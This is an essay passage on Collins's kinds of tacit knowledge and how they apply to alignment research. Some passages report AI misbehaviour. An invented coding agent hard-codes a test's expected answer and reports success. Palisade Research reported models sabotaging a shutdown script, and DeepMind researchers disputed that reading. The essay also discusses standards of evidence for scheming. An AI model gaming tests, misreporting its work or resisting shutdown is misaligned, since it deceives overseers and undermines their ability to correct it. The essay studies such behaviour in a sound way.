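Bricken and colleagues similarly relied on plots of how often each feature fired. A run could produce a second hump of features that fired extremely rarely, and they found most of those features hard to interpret. Someone who has seen plots from several good and bad runs can spot the hump at once, but its shape is hard to describe neatly in words. A paper can include the plot itself, but perhaps only a photograph of a band of grease. Here, ostensive knowledge counts as written down if a picture is enough to convey it. Collins concedes that logically even a physical object could count as an explicit record. He still calls such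 knowledge "tacit" because learners often need to walk round the object, ask questions and see someone take it apart.

*Logistically demanding knowledge* would take too much effort to write out. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who can find any part on request but could never list where everything is. A firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but it may sensibly decide not to if he is reliable.

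The equivalent for autoencoders is the record of everything a team tried and abandoned. A laboratory may run hundreds of training jobs to choose one learning rate, and few people would read a write-up of them all. Anthropic's monthly updates made it easier to share some of this. The team asked readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than finished papers, so it could report small results that were not worth an article.

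*Mismatched saliences* arise when the teller misjudges what the learner already knows. Nobody can tell a learner everything, so the teller has to guess what the learner needs to be told. *Tacit knowledge in water management* (Yao and Bell, 2022), a study of China's "Sponge City" flood-control programme, gives the example of a modeller who doesn't realise that a designer can't follow the jargon.

A newcomer could make a similar mistake with λ. Suppose a paper recommends λ = 5, and activity in the newcomer's model is twice as large as in the paper's model. If every number in x doubles and the features double with it, the reconstruction error quadruples because it is squared, but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ is half as strict. Anthropic's April 2024 update avoids this by first rescaling the data so that the average length of x is √n. A team that always rescales might not think to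 mention it, and a newcomer who had never heard of it would not know to ask.

*Unrecognised knowledge* is the strangest of the five, because the person who has it doesn't know it matters. Collins's example is the TEA laser's top leads, the wires that connect large capacitors to the upper electrode. He explains in a Physics Today *Q&A* that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning it resists a sudden rush of current, so the laser would not fire. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor up next to the electrode and copied it.

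Bob Harrison, whom Collins watched building his first TEA laser, had been told that the leads must be "short", but only experienced builders could judge what counted as short. He made them short by his own standards, and the laser failed. To shorten them further, he eventually mounted the capacitors upside down in a strong steel frame. Later, when builders understood this part of the laser as a piece of electronics, they accepted a limit of 8 inches (about 20 cm), which people without their experience could also apply.

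Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the early builders knew nothing about top leads. In his view, they copied a design that happened to have short ones, and copying well isn't knowledge. He seems right about anyone who copied the frame without thinking about the wires. But Harrison knew that the length mattered, though he was wrong about how much. For a laboratory that depends on such a habit, it makes little difference what philosophers call it, because the laser stops working if the people with the habit leave and their successors work from the diagram.

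Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder could easily have been a habit of this sort. A team that did it for tidiness would have had fewer dead features without knowing why, and might have left it out of the paper. There is no record of such a team, but once Gao and colleagues tested the choice, anyone could copy it deliberately. The word "dead" also has a history like that of "short". Bricken and colleagues meant a feature that had been inactive for 12,500 training steps, while later papers meant one inactive for about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Readers can compare percentages of dead features from different papers only if they know which definition each paper uses.

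### Any one item, but never all of them

Collins thinks that even a determined field could not write all of these things down, although each of them could be said. His reasons differ between the sub-kinds. Ending concealment would require everyone to stop keeping secrets, which he considers about as likely as the end of crime. Writing out everything that is logistically demanding will always be too much work. Removing mismatched saliences would require people to know what is in one another's heads, which he thinks is feasible only in very small groups that live or work together, such as married couples or sports teams. Recognising everything that is still unrecognised would require science to be complete.

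He concludes that any piece of relational tacit knowledge can be made explicit, but never all of it at once. On his scale of "cannot", the obstacle is at least one of logistic practice. What counts as relational tacit knowledge also keeps changing. The 20 cm limit stopped being tacit once the electronics behind it was understood, but by then builders were presumably relying on some other habit that nobody had noticed.

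The argument is sound, but it has less force for a research group, because someone replicating a result needs perhaps a dozen pieces of relational tacit knowledge, and a patient author could supply most of them. Neither the author nor the replicator knows in advance which ones are needed. This is a reason to let a newcomer attempt the work early and write down whatever stops them. A longer appendix written by guesswork will probably explain a lot that the reader already knows.

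### Recovering what the authors left out

A reader can sometimes work out what an author didn't say. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system of AI agents that tries to write working code for a machine-learning paper, and they organised it around Collins's three kinds. They define each kind by what the agents need in order to settle a decision that the paper leaves open:

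- A decision is relational if the agents can settle it once they have the text and code of the works that the paper cites.
- It is somatic if they also have to run their own code and look at the errors and results.
- It is collective if they need to compare many other papers with similar code.

On 40 recent papers, the agents' code differed in performance from the official code by an average of 10.04%. Li and colleagues report this as a 24.68% improvement over the strongest earlier system.

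The borrowed labels are misleading because Collins classifies tacit knowledge by why it is unwritten, while Li and colleagues classify it by where a machine could find it. Their somatic decisions include training schedules and the order of dimensions in a table of numbers, and their collective ones include standard ways of preparing data. An author could have stated any of these in a line, so on Collins's definitions most of them are relational. Li and colleagues also count a decision as tacit knowledge only if the agents can recover it with all the resources listed, so their results cannot show how much knowledge remains out of reach. Still, the system works, which suggests that machines can now fill many of the gaps that once required a phone call, at least where related code is public and there is a known result to aim for.

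Deng and Liu's *The Relic Condition* was more ambitious. It rebuilt two scholars' working rules from their publications, using about 1,742 pages for Scholar A and 35 papers, chapters and longer works for Scholar B. Deng and Liu looked for recurring habits, such as how each scholar defines a problem, what they count as evidence and which moves they refuse to make. They then wrote these habits as constraints on a general-purpose language model, without retraining it.

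The resulting "scholar-bots" reviewed papers, advised doctoral students, wrote lectures and debated each other. Three senior academics approved the reviews and the advice to students but had more reservations about the lectures, often because these did not allow for questions. None of the six overall assessments placed either bot below Senior Lecturer in the Australian system. The bots differed in ways that fitted their sources. Scholar A's was better at enforcing the boundaries of a concept, and Scholar B's at turning concepts into research designs. When Deng and Liu reversed the speaking order in the debate, each bot kept its main commitments. Ten research students rated the bots at 6.68 out of 7 on average, but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and nearly every score was at the top of the scale.

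Deng and Liu argue that the bots recovered mainly relational tacit knowledge. Scholars seldom state their thresholds and rules of thumb because their peers share the background, but they apply them consistently enough in print for a reader to infer them. Deng and Liu say that the somatic and collective sides of scholarship, such as the feel of a seminar, remained largely out of reach, and that universities mostly hire people for the rest.

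The study cannot quite support that division. A reviewer's sense of what is good enough for a field looks collective on Collins's definitions, and the bots did well at reviewing. They may have got it from the scholars' publications, or the underlying model may already have had it from training on other work in the field. Deng and Liu say that leading chatbots without the constraints did not reach the standard across the four tasks, but this was an author's own judgement and they do not tabulate those trials. They also withheld the prompts and the extracted rules so that the paper could not serve as a manual for copying scholars. That may be responsible, but anyone who wants to check the result lacks the kind of concealed knowledge whose absence stopped the laser builders.

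### "It can't be taught"

In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, Lynch (2013) argues that calling knowledge tacit or explicit is often a move in a dispute rather than a description of the knowledge. He concentrates on relational tacit knowledge because it is the kind where it is least clear whether something is tacit, though Collins finds it less interesting than the collective kind. People have exploited that ambiguity in labour conflicts and in defending the autonomy of professions. For example, a craftsman might protect his job by saying that no manual could contain his skill, and a manager who wants to replace him might disagree. Lynch proposes that sociologists stop treating tacit knowledge as something people possess and study how they use the distinction in particular conflicts.

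Collins's own cases give Lynch some support. Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, perhaps developed for the military, and the Russians apparently did nothing to correct them. Deng and Liu also have a stake in the claim that scholars' reasoning is easy to extract, since it would make their call for legal protection more urgent.

But a motive does not make a claim false. The banister rail worked regardless of who benefited from the belief that the laser's electrodes needed precise machining, and people could learn this only by trying it. Studying only disputes would leave out this kind of evidence.

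The same caution applies when an alignment researcher says that a skill, such as knowing when an autoencoder has trained properly, "can't be taught". The researcher may be right, but also benefits from being hard to replace and not having to write documentation. The phrase can also mean either that the skill is hard to write down or that nobody can learn it from someone else. Checkhov's patience was hard to describe in a paper, but the Glasgow group learned it by working beside him for a couple of weeks. If a researcher means that nobody could learn the skill even that way, it is fair to ask who has tried, with whom and for how long.

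## Somatic tacit knowledge and trained intuition

Somatic tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of the physical make-up of the body or brain, even when its holder is willing to share everything. A person cannot learn to balance on a bicycle just by being told how, whereas Checkhov could have told the Glasgow group about shorter threads in one sentence.

Collins divides somatic tacit knowledge into two kinds. Somatic-limit tacit knowledge is what people can't learn from written instructions because their brains and reactions are too slow, although a fast enough machine could follow the same instructions. Somatic-affordance tacit knowledge is what a human body or brain can do because of the material it is made of, when engineers can't yet get the same result from other materials. Collins gives the example of a sieve, which can sort a pile of irregular stones with a few minutes of shaking.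 Calculating which stones fall through would require knowing the shape of each one, its friction against the others, and the length and vigour of the shaking. He thinks parts of the brain may be just as hard to imitate, and no more mysterious.

### The typist and the keyboard

Collins asks readers who can touch-type to write out the keyboard's three rows of letters without looking. He couldn't do it himself, although he was typing the passage fairly accurately. The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013) reports a more careful version of the test. Typists who averaged 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard, and on average they got 57% right. They did better than Collins expected, since he told readers they would probably have "no idea", but the letters they could place are far too few to explain how they type.

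An earlier study, *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), asked skilled typists to judge the direction from one letter to another. Some imagined the keyboard, some looked at it, and some typed the two letters first. Those who only imagined it made larger errors and took longer than either other group. So typists can recover some of the layout by watching what their fingers do. But they can't type 72 words a minute by consulting the layout, even though it is printed on the keys.

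Collins also points out that typists produce the same text in different ways. Skilled copy typists can type nonsense about as fast as meaningful text. Collins himself finds copying nonsense almost impossible, because he can type words efficiently only if they mean something to him.

He concludes that these limits are limits of people, not of the knowledge itself. People type more slowly when they attend to the keys, but he says "that's just us", because a typing machine doesn't have this problem.

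### From rules to recognition

Collins was arguing mainly against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence who put the body at the centre of his account of skill. With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus described five stages of learning, using driving as an example. A novice follows rules, such as changing gear at 20 miles an hour, and drives jerkily. An advanced beginner also uses cues that nobody has spelled out, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver has too many cues to calculate with, so relies more on intuition. A proficient driver recognises whole traffic situations the way an advanced beginner recognises engine sounds. An expert responds to them fluidly, can't name the cues, and may arrive at work with no memory of the journey.

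Collins agrees that people usually perform better once they stop thinking about the rules, but he denies that all skills develop this way. Learner cyclists have no rule-following stage and keep falling off until they improve. Copy typists have little left to learn after the third stage. For some tasks, such as reciting a tongue-twister or spelling a difficult word, people do best when they concentrate hard on what they are doing.

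They also disagreed about machines. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars because driving relied on skills that nobody could lay out as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis have since proved Dreyfus wrong about driving, but his point about instructions holds up better, since these cars rely heavily on software that learned from examples.

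Chess also counted against Dreyfus. In 1972 he argued that chess programs needed something like a master's ability to see parts of the board as promising or threatening. IBM's Deep Blue beat grandmasters without that ability, mostly by calculating a few moves further ahead than they could. Dreyfus conceded in 1997 that he had had "no right to talk of necessity".

Collins then imagines chess players who live long enough to spend a hundred years on each move. Grandmasters could calculate as far ahead as the computer, and he thinks they would, because they would win more games. If good chess just means winning, a grandmaster's intuition is a way of coping with too little time. Explaining how grandmasters recognise a good position is a separate problem, though Collins sees no reason in principle why science couldn't solve it.

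### Three candidates from alignment research

Alignment researchers do almost nothing with their hands that affects their results, so any somatic tacit knowledge they have must be in the brain. Collins counts such knowledge as somatic. He says a poor mathematician couldn't use written rules for solving differential equations without also acquiring the right brain pathways. Henry suggests that a similar limit may explain why patients in his study rarely mentioned their doctor's tone of voice. They may have been unable to follow it while also talking and remembering their symptoms.

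The three cases below are invented, and their classification is inferred from Collins's definitions. His example of chess without a clock suggests a test. If a newcomer with unlimited time and the same records would reach the expert's verdict, the newcomer lacked only speed, which is a somatic limit; otherwise, the newcomer lacked something else.

A researcher is skimming transcripts of an AI coding agent working on its own. In one, the agent has to fix a function that fails its test. It reads the test file twice, changes one line and reports success. The researcher stops scrolling before she knows why. When she looks again, she sees that the new line returns the answer the test expects, whatever the input.

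A newcomer with a week to spare would also find that line in the transcript. He might still not know whether to report it, because one group would treat it as a routine nuisance and another as the kind of behaviour it exists to study. More time won't help him decide, because the answer depends on collective knowledge.

**A training curve.** A colleague glances at a plot of a model's error during training and says that the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, is too high. Some of what he knows is relational. Plotting software often smooths such curves, for instance by plotting

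sₜ = β sₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) xₜ

where xₜ is the actual error at step t and sₜ is the plotted value. With β = 0.99, an error that jumps by 2 for a single step raises the plotted curve by only 0.02. A newcomer who doesn't know about the smoothing will miss the jump, but one line in the documentation would fix that.

The rest is mostly recognising shapes. With enough time, the newcomer could compare the plot with hundreds of old ones, or calculate how far each value lies from the average of the previous 100. Reading the training curve is therefore the closest of the three cases to typing. It also resembles ostensive knowledge, which people can pass on by showing a picture. If six labelled plots are enough to teach him, the knowledge is ostensive and therefore relational. If he needs several hundred, with someone correcting him each time, it is somatic, because he is training his brain much as a weightlifter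 trains a muscle, to use Collins's comparison.

A theorist hears a plan for proving that an AI system can safely hand control to a successor that uses the same axioms. The plan requires the system to first prove that whatever its successor proves is true. She immediately says it won't work. She could explain that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. She may have been thinking of this result, or she may only have felt that the plan resembled others that had failed.

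The theorist's doubt came before there was a proof to check. A patient newcomer could find the mistake in a finished proof by checking every line. To reach the same doubt as early without her experience, the newcomer might have to try one route after another, as in chess without a clock but with many more possible moves.

### Where a theorist's hunch belongs

*The Sociology of Theoretical Physics* (Reyes Galindo, 2011), a doctoral thesis that Collins co-supervised, offers the closest evidence on theorists. Reyes Galindo asked most of the physicists he interviewed whether anything besides experiment and mathematics guided their work. All of them named physical intuition but had great trouble defining it. Mitchison began several answers, fell silent for a long time, and eventually described it as having a picture of how things behave. Berry asked Reyes Galindo why he expected an answer.

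Reyes Galindo classifies this intuition as somatic by ruling out the other two kinds of tacit knowledge. He says it isn't relational, because the physicists are unable to express it rather than merely leaving it out, nor is it collective, because individuals acquire it by attempting problems. He sees no difficulty in applying "somatic" to thinking, since "the brain is part of the body".

The elimination works only if there are no other kinds of tacit knowledge. Soler and Zwart argue that there may be one, the individual intellectual tacit knowledge that they came across while dividing relational knowledge into sub-types. The interviews are also weaker evidence than they look, because failing to define intuition in general is different from failing to give a reason for a particular hunch. After his protest, Berry gave a helpful description of how a physicist sees that a new problem resembles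 an old one except for some crucial aspect. A student could reasonably ask him which old problem and which aspect he had in mind.

Reyes Galindo suggests that immersion in real research may be the only way to fully grasp this intuition, whereas Collins thinks science could in principle explain any somatic tacit knowledge.

That leaves three ways to classify a trained but unstated judgement. If it is somatic, the obstacle to stating it is in the brain. This fits the training curve well, and also fits how quickly the researcher noticed the transcript. It fits the theorist's doubt if unlimited time or a suitable machine could substitute for her experience.

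The judgement might instead be relational, meaning that its holder could state it if someone questioned her long enough. This is plausible for the transcript, where a second look revealed the reason, and for the part of the training curve that depends on smoothing. It also fits the theorist if her doubt came from the result about formal systems. This explanation fails if she still can't say what bothered her after a month of thought.

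The reason someone gives for a judgement afterwards may not be what prompted it. Mitchison described rationality as something physicists apply "retrospectively to check it out". A newcomer can still use the stated reason if it lets him predict the expert's next 50 verdicts.

A fourth kind of tacit knowledge is harder to justify on Collins's own principle, because he sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps people from writing it down. "Individual" describes who has the knowledge and "intellectual" describes what it is for, but neither describes an obstacle to writing it down. The expert's personal history might be one, since Romero, another of the physicists, said that each good physicist builds up an intuition in his own style. But a full account of every problem a theorist had worked on would only be very long, which makes it logistically demanding and therefore relational. The transcript and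 the curve don't seem to need a fourth kind, since any capable person could presumably learn to read them with enough practice.

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, propose a different obstacle, which is that some tacit knowledge disappears when someone spells it out, whereas other tacit knowledge can be brought out by a new question. Such a loss might occur when a theorist tries to analyse her sense of a problem. But they demonstrate the effect in a computer memory, not in people, and two of the four authors are affiliated with a company that sells a version of that memory. Their human example, Polanyi's pianist, already fits Collins's category of somatic tacit knowledge.

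Somatic and relational tacit knowledge therefore cover the three candidates, so no fourth kind is needed, although one judgement may contain both. Soler and Zwart's category is still useful as a reminder to consider who holds the knowledge. A firm that loses a typist can hire another, but it may be unable to replace a theorist if nobody else knows the failed proofs she has accumulated.

### Copying a skill that nobody can state

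If a trained intuition is somatic, a machine may be able to reproduce it even though no text could teach it. Chuma and colleagues describe a line of systems, from the Go program AlphaGo to the theorem prover AlphaProof, in which, roughly, a trained network proposes moves or proof steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects the results. The checker may be the rules of the game or the proof-checking language Lean, and training uses its verdicts to improve the network. Such systems now prove open conjectures. The intuition about which steps are worth trying is in the network's weights, and nobody can state it. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the checker has moved the tacit part of the work but not removed it.

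In 2010 Collins wrote that brains could see patterns in a game of chess but that nobody could make anything in silicon that could do the same. Newer systems have made that doubt out of date. He was describing the technology of the time rather than a limit in principle, so these systems support his view that somatic skills can be mechanised, though they don't show that machines recognise patterns as people do.

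A similar system might learn to predict which proofs will fail. It would help less if the theorist's real worry was that the proof would succeed with a bad definition of a "safe" handover, because Lean can't check whether the definition is a good one.

A team could train a model on its reviewers' verdicts about transcripts and training curves, as recent experiments have done with other expert judgements. The training data would need to include the ordinary cases that reviewers passed over as well as the ones they flagged, and a paper with three striking transcripts doesn't include the ordinary ones. The model would also learn the reviewers' mistakes unless someone had investigated what actually happened in each case.

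New reviewers need the same sort of material, along with practice and correction. On the Dreyfus account, written rules still help beginners, so a checklist is useful for catching systems that changed the tests or hard-coded the expected answer. Experienced reviewers may need it too. Finding a hidden trick in a transcript could require deliberate attention even from experts, as spelling a difficult word does, and reviewers who rely on fluent reading could miss it.

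The somatic part of what alignment researchers call intuition is probably mostly speed. It lets someone pick out one transcript in 500, or drop a line of proof after a minute instead of a month. In all three cases, the correctness of the verdict seems to depend in large part on facts that someone could state or on the group's standards. This inference rests on invented examples, and it would be wrong if careful newcomers, given ample time, the relevant facts and the group's agreed standards, still failed to reach the experts' verdicts.

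## Collective tacit knowledge: what only members of a group can judge

A newcomer with unlimited time could find the line of code that cheats a test and still not know whether his new colleagues would think it worth reporting. Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective. He thinks he has explained most of what was mysterious about relational and somatic knowledge, but in a 2010 magazine article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that collective knowledge holds "the one real mystery left".

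### Traffic and dancing

Collins makes his case in several places. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Some actions are correct only by a group's current standards.
2. Those standards vary with the situation and change over time.
3. No list of rules settles how to apply them, because people have to interpret the rules as well.
4. So a person or machine has to take part in the group to go on judging correctly.

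Collins's favourite example is cycling in traffic. The physics of balancing is the same everywhere, but a cyclist at a busy junction also has to make eye contact with drivers so that she gets across safely without provoking them. How she does this depends on the city, and Collins notes that riding in Amsterdam differs from riding in London or Beijing. She can learn from a highway code who has right of way, but not how long to wait before assuming that a driver has given it up.

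His other example comes from an episode of *Star Trek*. He discusses it in an early book chapter, which the blog post *what is tacit knowledge?* (2021) quotes at length. Mr Data, an android, copies a set of dance steps perfectly after one demonstration, and his teacher tells him that now he only has to improvise. Collins thinks the episode stops being believable here. A dancer who improvises has to depart from the steps, but only as far as the other people on the floor will accept, and nobody has ever said how far that is. People can easily make fun of someone who overdoes it, even though they would find it very hard to explain what he did wrong.

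Members of a group can often state their verdicts. In Henry's study of doctors and patients, one woman said she was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one. Henry doubts, however, that anyone could turn such judgements into a formula for predicting which doctors patients will find kind.

The first two steps seem right for traffic and dancing, but the other two have drawn objections. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, accepts that people read social cues tacitly, but argues that if they can detect the cues at all, somebody could in principle identify them, write them down and program a machine to use them. Collins answers that the knowledge is in society, not in the individual who detects the cues. Taber finds this a bold claim that many readers will not accept without more argument.

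Driving has since become a test case. Lowney recalls that Collins, like Dreyfus, made a sceptical prediction about computer drivers, but Collins based his on collective knowledge rather than bodily skill. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so machines can evidently learn a good deal of what Collins had in mind. But the taxi companies employ people who live in those cities to investigate failures and retrain the cars. If drivers in one city gradually changed the meaning of flashing their headlights from "after you" to "I'm coming through", a car trained before the change would misread the signal until somebody noticed and retrained it.

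Collins has partly changed his view. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that recent neural networks could potentially keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. The blogger who quotes the *Star Trek* passage wonders whether being embedded in a society differs from having the right training data. If it doesn't, "taking part" in step 4 may mean only regularly receiving the group's latest judgments.

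The early chapter gives a partial answer. Collins argues that even if engineers could transfer every settled piece of tacit knowledge to a neural network, the network would not have helped to settle it. To do that, it would have had to fit into society as human scientists do, and he did not know how anyone could have arranged this. He is making two claims, one about following a group's standards and one about helping to set them. Machines have made the first look much weaker. The second is harder to test because it depends partly on whether people would treat a machine's opinion as a reason to change their own.

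### Salutes and greetings

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch coined two terms for the actions involved. In a mimeomorphic action, repeating the movement repeats the action. Examples are a salute and the spraying of a chair by the machine that replays a worker's movements. In a polimorphic action, the movement has to change with the social situation. Collins and Thorne use the example of greeting someone. A cheerful wave to a friend across the street is a greeting, but the tenth such wave to the same friend in an hour looks like a joke or a sign that something is wrong.

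Whether an action is mimeomorphic or polimorphic depends on what people want from it. People are content to perform a mimeomorphic action the same way whenever the same situation comes up, so a machine only needs to reproduce the movements. The distinction doesn't depend on complexity, since a very intricate task can be mimeomorphic and a nod can be polimorphic.

Alignment research seems to contain both mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. Running a fixed set of test questions through a model and scoring the answers with a fixed script is mimeomorphic. Describing the result is often polimorphic, because what a sentence conveys depends on the setting. "The model lied to the user" may be harmless shorthand in a meeting where everyone has seen the transcript, a serious overstatement in a press release, or a challenge in front of a sceptical reviewer.

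Collins and Thorne use the distinction to explain where machines should do well in science. They call a field such as molecular biology "hypernormal" because its members disagree so little about procedures and assumptions that students have absorbed them all by the end of a PhD. Progress then consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, which they think machines could help with. They place sciences closely tied to policy, such as the study of Covid lockdowns, at the other end, because people in those fields always have to judge how others will behave and what matters most. Training a sparse autoencoder with a standard library is probably close to the hypernormal end by now, but deciding whether its features are informative about safety is not.

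### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins's most detailed evidence that experts use this kind of knowledge is the survey in which gravitational-wave physicists dismissed a well-presented paper as fringe work. The paper attacked the field's standard detectors, interferometers that compare laser beams sent through long vacuum tubes. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for ignoring it.

Collins and Thorne can imagine a formal rule for only one of the eight, the closed circle of citations, and they call the other judgements tacit. This seems too strict. In the table below, the self-citation index is their idea, and the other rules illustrate what someone might try.

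| Reason for ignoring the paper | A rule someone could write | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere | None | Nearly everything, since this works before anyone considers a particular paper |
| The style seemed wrong | None in words, though a classifier might learn to detect it | Which oddities matter |
| They had never heard of the journal | Check a list of accepted journals | Which journals to put on the list |
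| They had never heard of the author | Search the field's publications for the name | How obscure is too obscure |
| They had never come across this or a similar article by the author | Search for the author's earlier papers | What counts as similar |
| The author had little record of scientific accomplishment | Count publications or citations | Which work counts as an accomplishment |
| The journal and paper drew on a closed circle of authors and citations | Calculate an index of self-citation | Where to set the threshold |
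| It was a typical anti-relativity paper, and the genre was out of date | Flag papers that dispute relativity | Whether the question is really closed |

A clerk with a database could therefore do much of the checking for five of the reasons, and some of it for the complaint about relativity. Attention and style are hard to put into written rules. The clerk would also make mistakes that a physicist would not. For example, a student's first paper would fail the checks on the author's name, earlier articles and record, yet physicists regularly read such papers. Collins and Thorne joke that their own paper might fail a self-citation test because it cites Collins so often.

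The physicists also knew that their habits could mislead them. One volunteered that they risked missing an unknown Einstein. They had made exceptions before, as when Joe Weber, who had earned the community's respect, got a hearing for his claim that an older type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. Collins and Thorne argue that a purely statistical measure of relevance would exclude all new ideas, because new ideas have no statistics in their favour.

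The survey is good evidence that these physicists relied on things outside the paper. It is much weaker evidence that only a member of the group could have reached the verdict, since the group was small and Collins had picked a paper he expected them to reject. It also doesn't show that they were right, because they ignored the paper and so none of them tested its argument. A judgment can meet a group's standards and still be wrong, and Taber gives the example of cold fusion. Trained scientists at many laboratories, working by the standards of their fields, at first reported that they had replicated the result, and most of the laboratories later withdrew their reports.

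### Why Collins and Thorne doubt language models

According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to recognise fringe work mainly by talking to one another, in small groups whose members trust each other and control who joins. Language models learn mainly from text. A model might pick up similar criteria if enough of these conversations were published, but by then physicists would have largely settled the matter. Collins and Thorne conclude that the intelligence "is in the humans not the LLMs", and that models seem to get cleverer because people write down more of what they know and developers correct the models by hand.

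Collins and Thorne tested this with a new version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes hides a car and the other two hide goats. A game-show contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to box B, which now has a two-thirds chance of holding the car. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, 20 models all advised switching. All ten usable answers from people raised the possibility that a survivor would prefer the goat.

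The comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which may have prompted them to look for what had changed. Collins and Thorne also discarded four other replies. They predicted that models would handle the new version within a year or two, once people had discussed it in print. If a later model succeeds, they can attribute its success to that discussion, which makes their explanation hard to refute.

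Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail as soon as a question is new to the written record, is contradicted by AI systems that have since proved conjectures for which nobody had written down a proof. They accept that computers can contribute new knowledge in fields close to the hypernormal end, and mathematics arguably qualifies, because mathematicians agree so closely on what a proof is. Their claim could then still be true of judgements like whether to read a strange paper, but the goat puzzle provides little evidence about those.

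A second study offers some indirect evidence. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave customised versions of ChatGPT ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, a website that hosts fringe physics, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative. One topic was the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory predicts. On the first four questions about it, two experts scored the customised model 0 or 1 out of 10 and the ordinary model between 6 and 10.

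Collins and colleagues rightly present this as a warning about how easily someone could make a persuasive source of bad science. The ordinary model, by contrast, rejected the fringe claims much as the experts did, dismissing one as conjecture and saying that another had no known basis. When fringe ideas have been around for years, a model can apparently learn from the written record which side the mainstream is on. A strange paper that nobody has discussed yet is harder to judge.

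They also asked a panel of models to write up an invented detection of a pair made up of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be much heavier than 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the detector could not have found such a pair. The limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, so a model that overlooks it has failed to use explicit knowledge. That failure is not evidence that the model lacked collective tacit knowledge.

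### Three judgements in alignment research

At least three judgements in alignment research look partly collective by Collins's definitions. This is an inference, since none of the work on his scheme discusses these judgements.

One such judgement is what counts as evidence that a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides the fact. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models working through maths problems had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Such sabotage is not itself scheming, but many people read it as a sign of a drive for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions,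 to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), and some of them still interfered with the shutdown.

The two groups disagreed about the result but agreed on how to argue over it, as members of a single group would. Both accepted that ambiguous instructions would undermine the original interpretation, and both treated a reworded prompt as a fair test.

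Researchers disagree more sharply about the standards themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They criticised both for relying on anecdotes, attributing human traits too readily and lacking a strong theory of what they were testing. Much of what they ask for, such as a control condition, could go into a checklist. But reviewers can't use a checklist to decide which control is right for a new experiment, or how strongly a prompt may push a model towards a goal before the experimenter has in effect asked for the bad behaviour. They have to judge that by comparing the experiment with others the field has already accepted or rejected.

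Researchers also have to judge whether a toy model is informative. A toy model is a small network, often trained on artificial data, in which researchers hope to see clearly something that also happens in large networks. A team could decide to count a finding only if it survives a tenfold increase in network size, but it would still have to judge whether a finding survives when the effect gets weaker and its apparent cause stays the same. Someone who has seen several toy results fail to carry over to large networks will be harder to convince than someone who has seen them succeed, so two groups with different experience may sincerely disagree about the same network.

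Alignment researchers probably disagree most about what would count as solving the problem. Some interpretability researchers are satisfied with a detector that works, others want a complete account of the model, and theorists may reject both until someone has chosen the right definitions. No single experiment would settle this, because these groups would not agree on what it had shown.

Whether alignment is one collective or several therefore depends on which judgement is being made. Collins pictures society as fractal, with small groups nested inside larger ones. A gravitational-wave physicist belongs to her specialty, to physics and to the speakers of her language, and has learned different standards from each. In alignment, Palisade and Google DeepMind seem to belong to the same group in judging whether a prompt is ambiguous, but a theorist and an engineer who builds detectors may belong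 to different groups in judging what success would look like. People's responses to criticism from the other side are a rough test of whether they share its standards. Those who rerun or defend the experiment accept the critic's standards at least in part, while those who ignore the criticism probably don't.

The physicists in Collins's survey had all served an apprenticeship in physics before they specialised. Alignment researchers come from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and other fields, so they share less training. A newcomer who learns one laboratory's idea of good evidence could easily mistake it for the whole field's.

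### Does the group know anything that its members don't?

Collins means "collective" literally. According to Taber, he thinks the brains in a society are connected much like the neurons in one brain, and that individuals live off the society's knowledge like parasites. He also offers a milder version for the "ontologically bashful". In his 2014 introduction to a book on the tacit, Turner takes this phrase to mean people who would rather not believe in a group mind.

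The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks there is no need for any version of collective tacit knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he accuses Collins of confusing "collective" with "social". Learning from other people, correcting them and adjusting to what they do are all social, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean people share a single body of knowledge. He traces the mistake to philosophers in the tradition of Kant, who worked out what a statement logically presupposes and then assumed that whole groups held the presupposition. In *Understanding the Tacit* (2013), he describes an alternative in which each person has their own habits and skills and adjusts them to things anyone can observe, such as rituals and performances.

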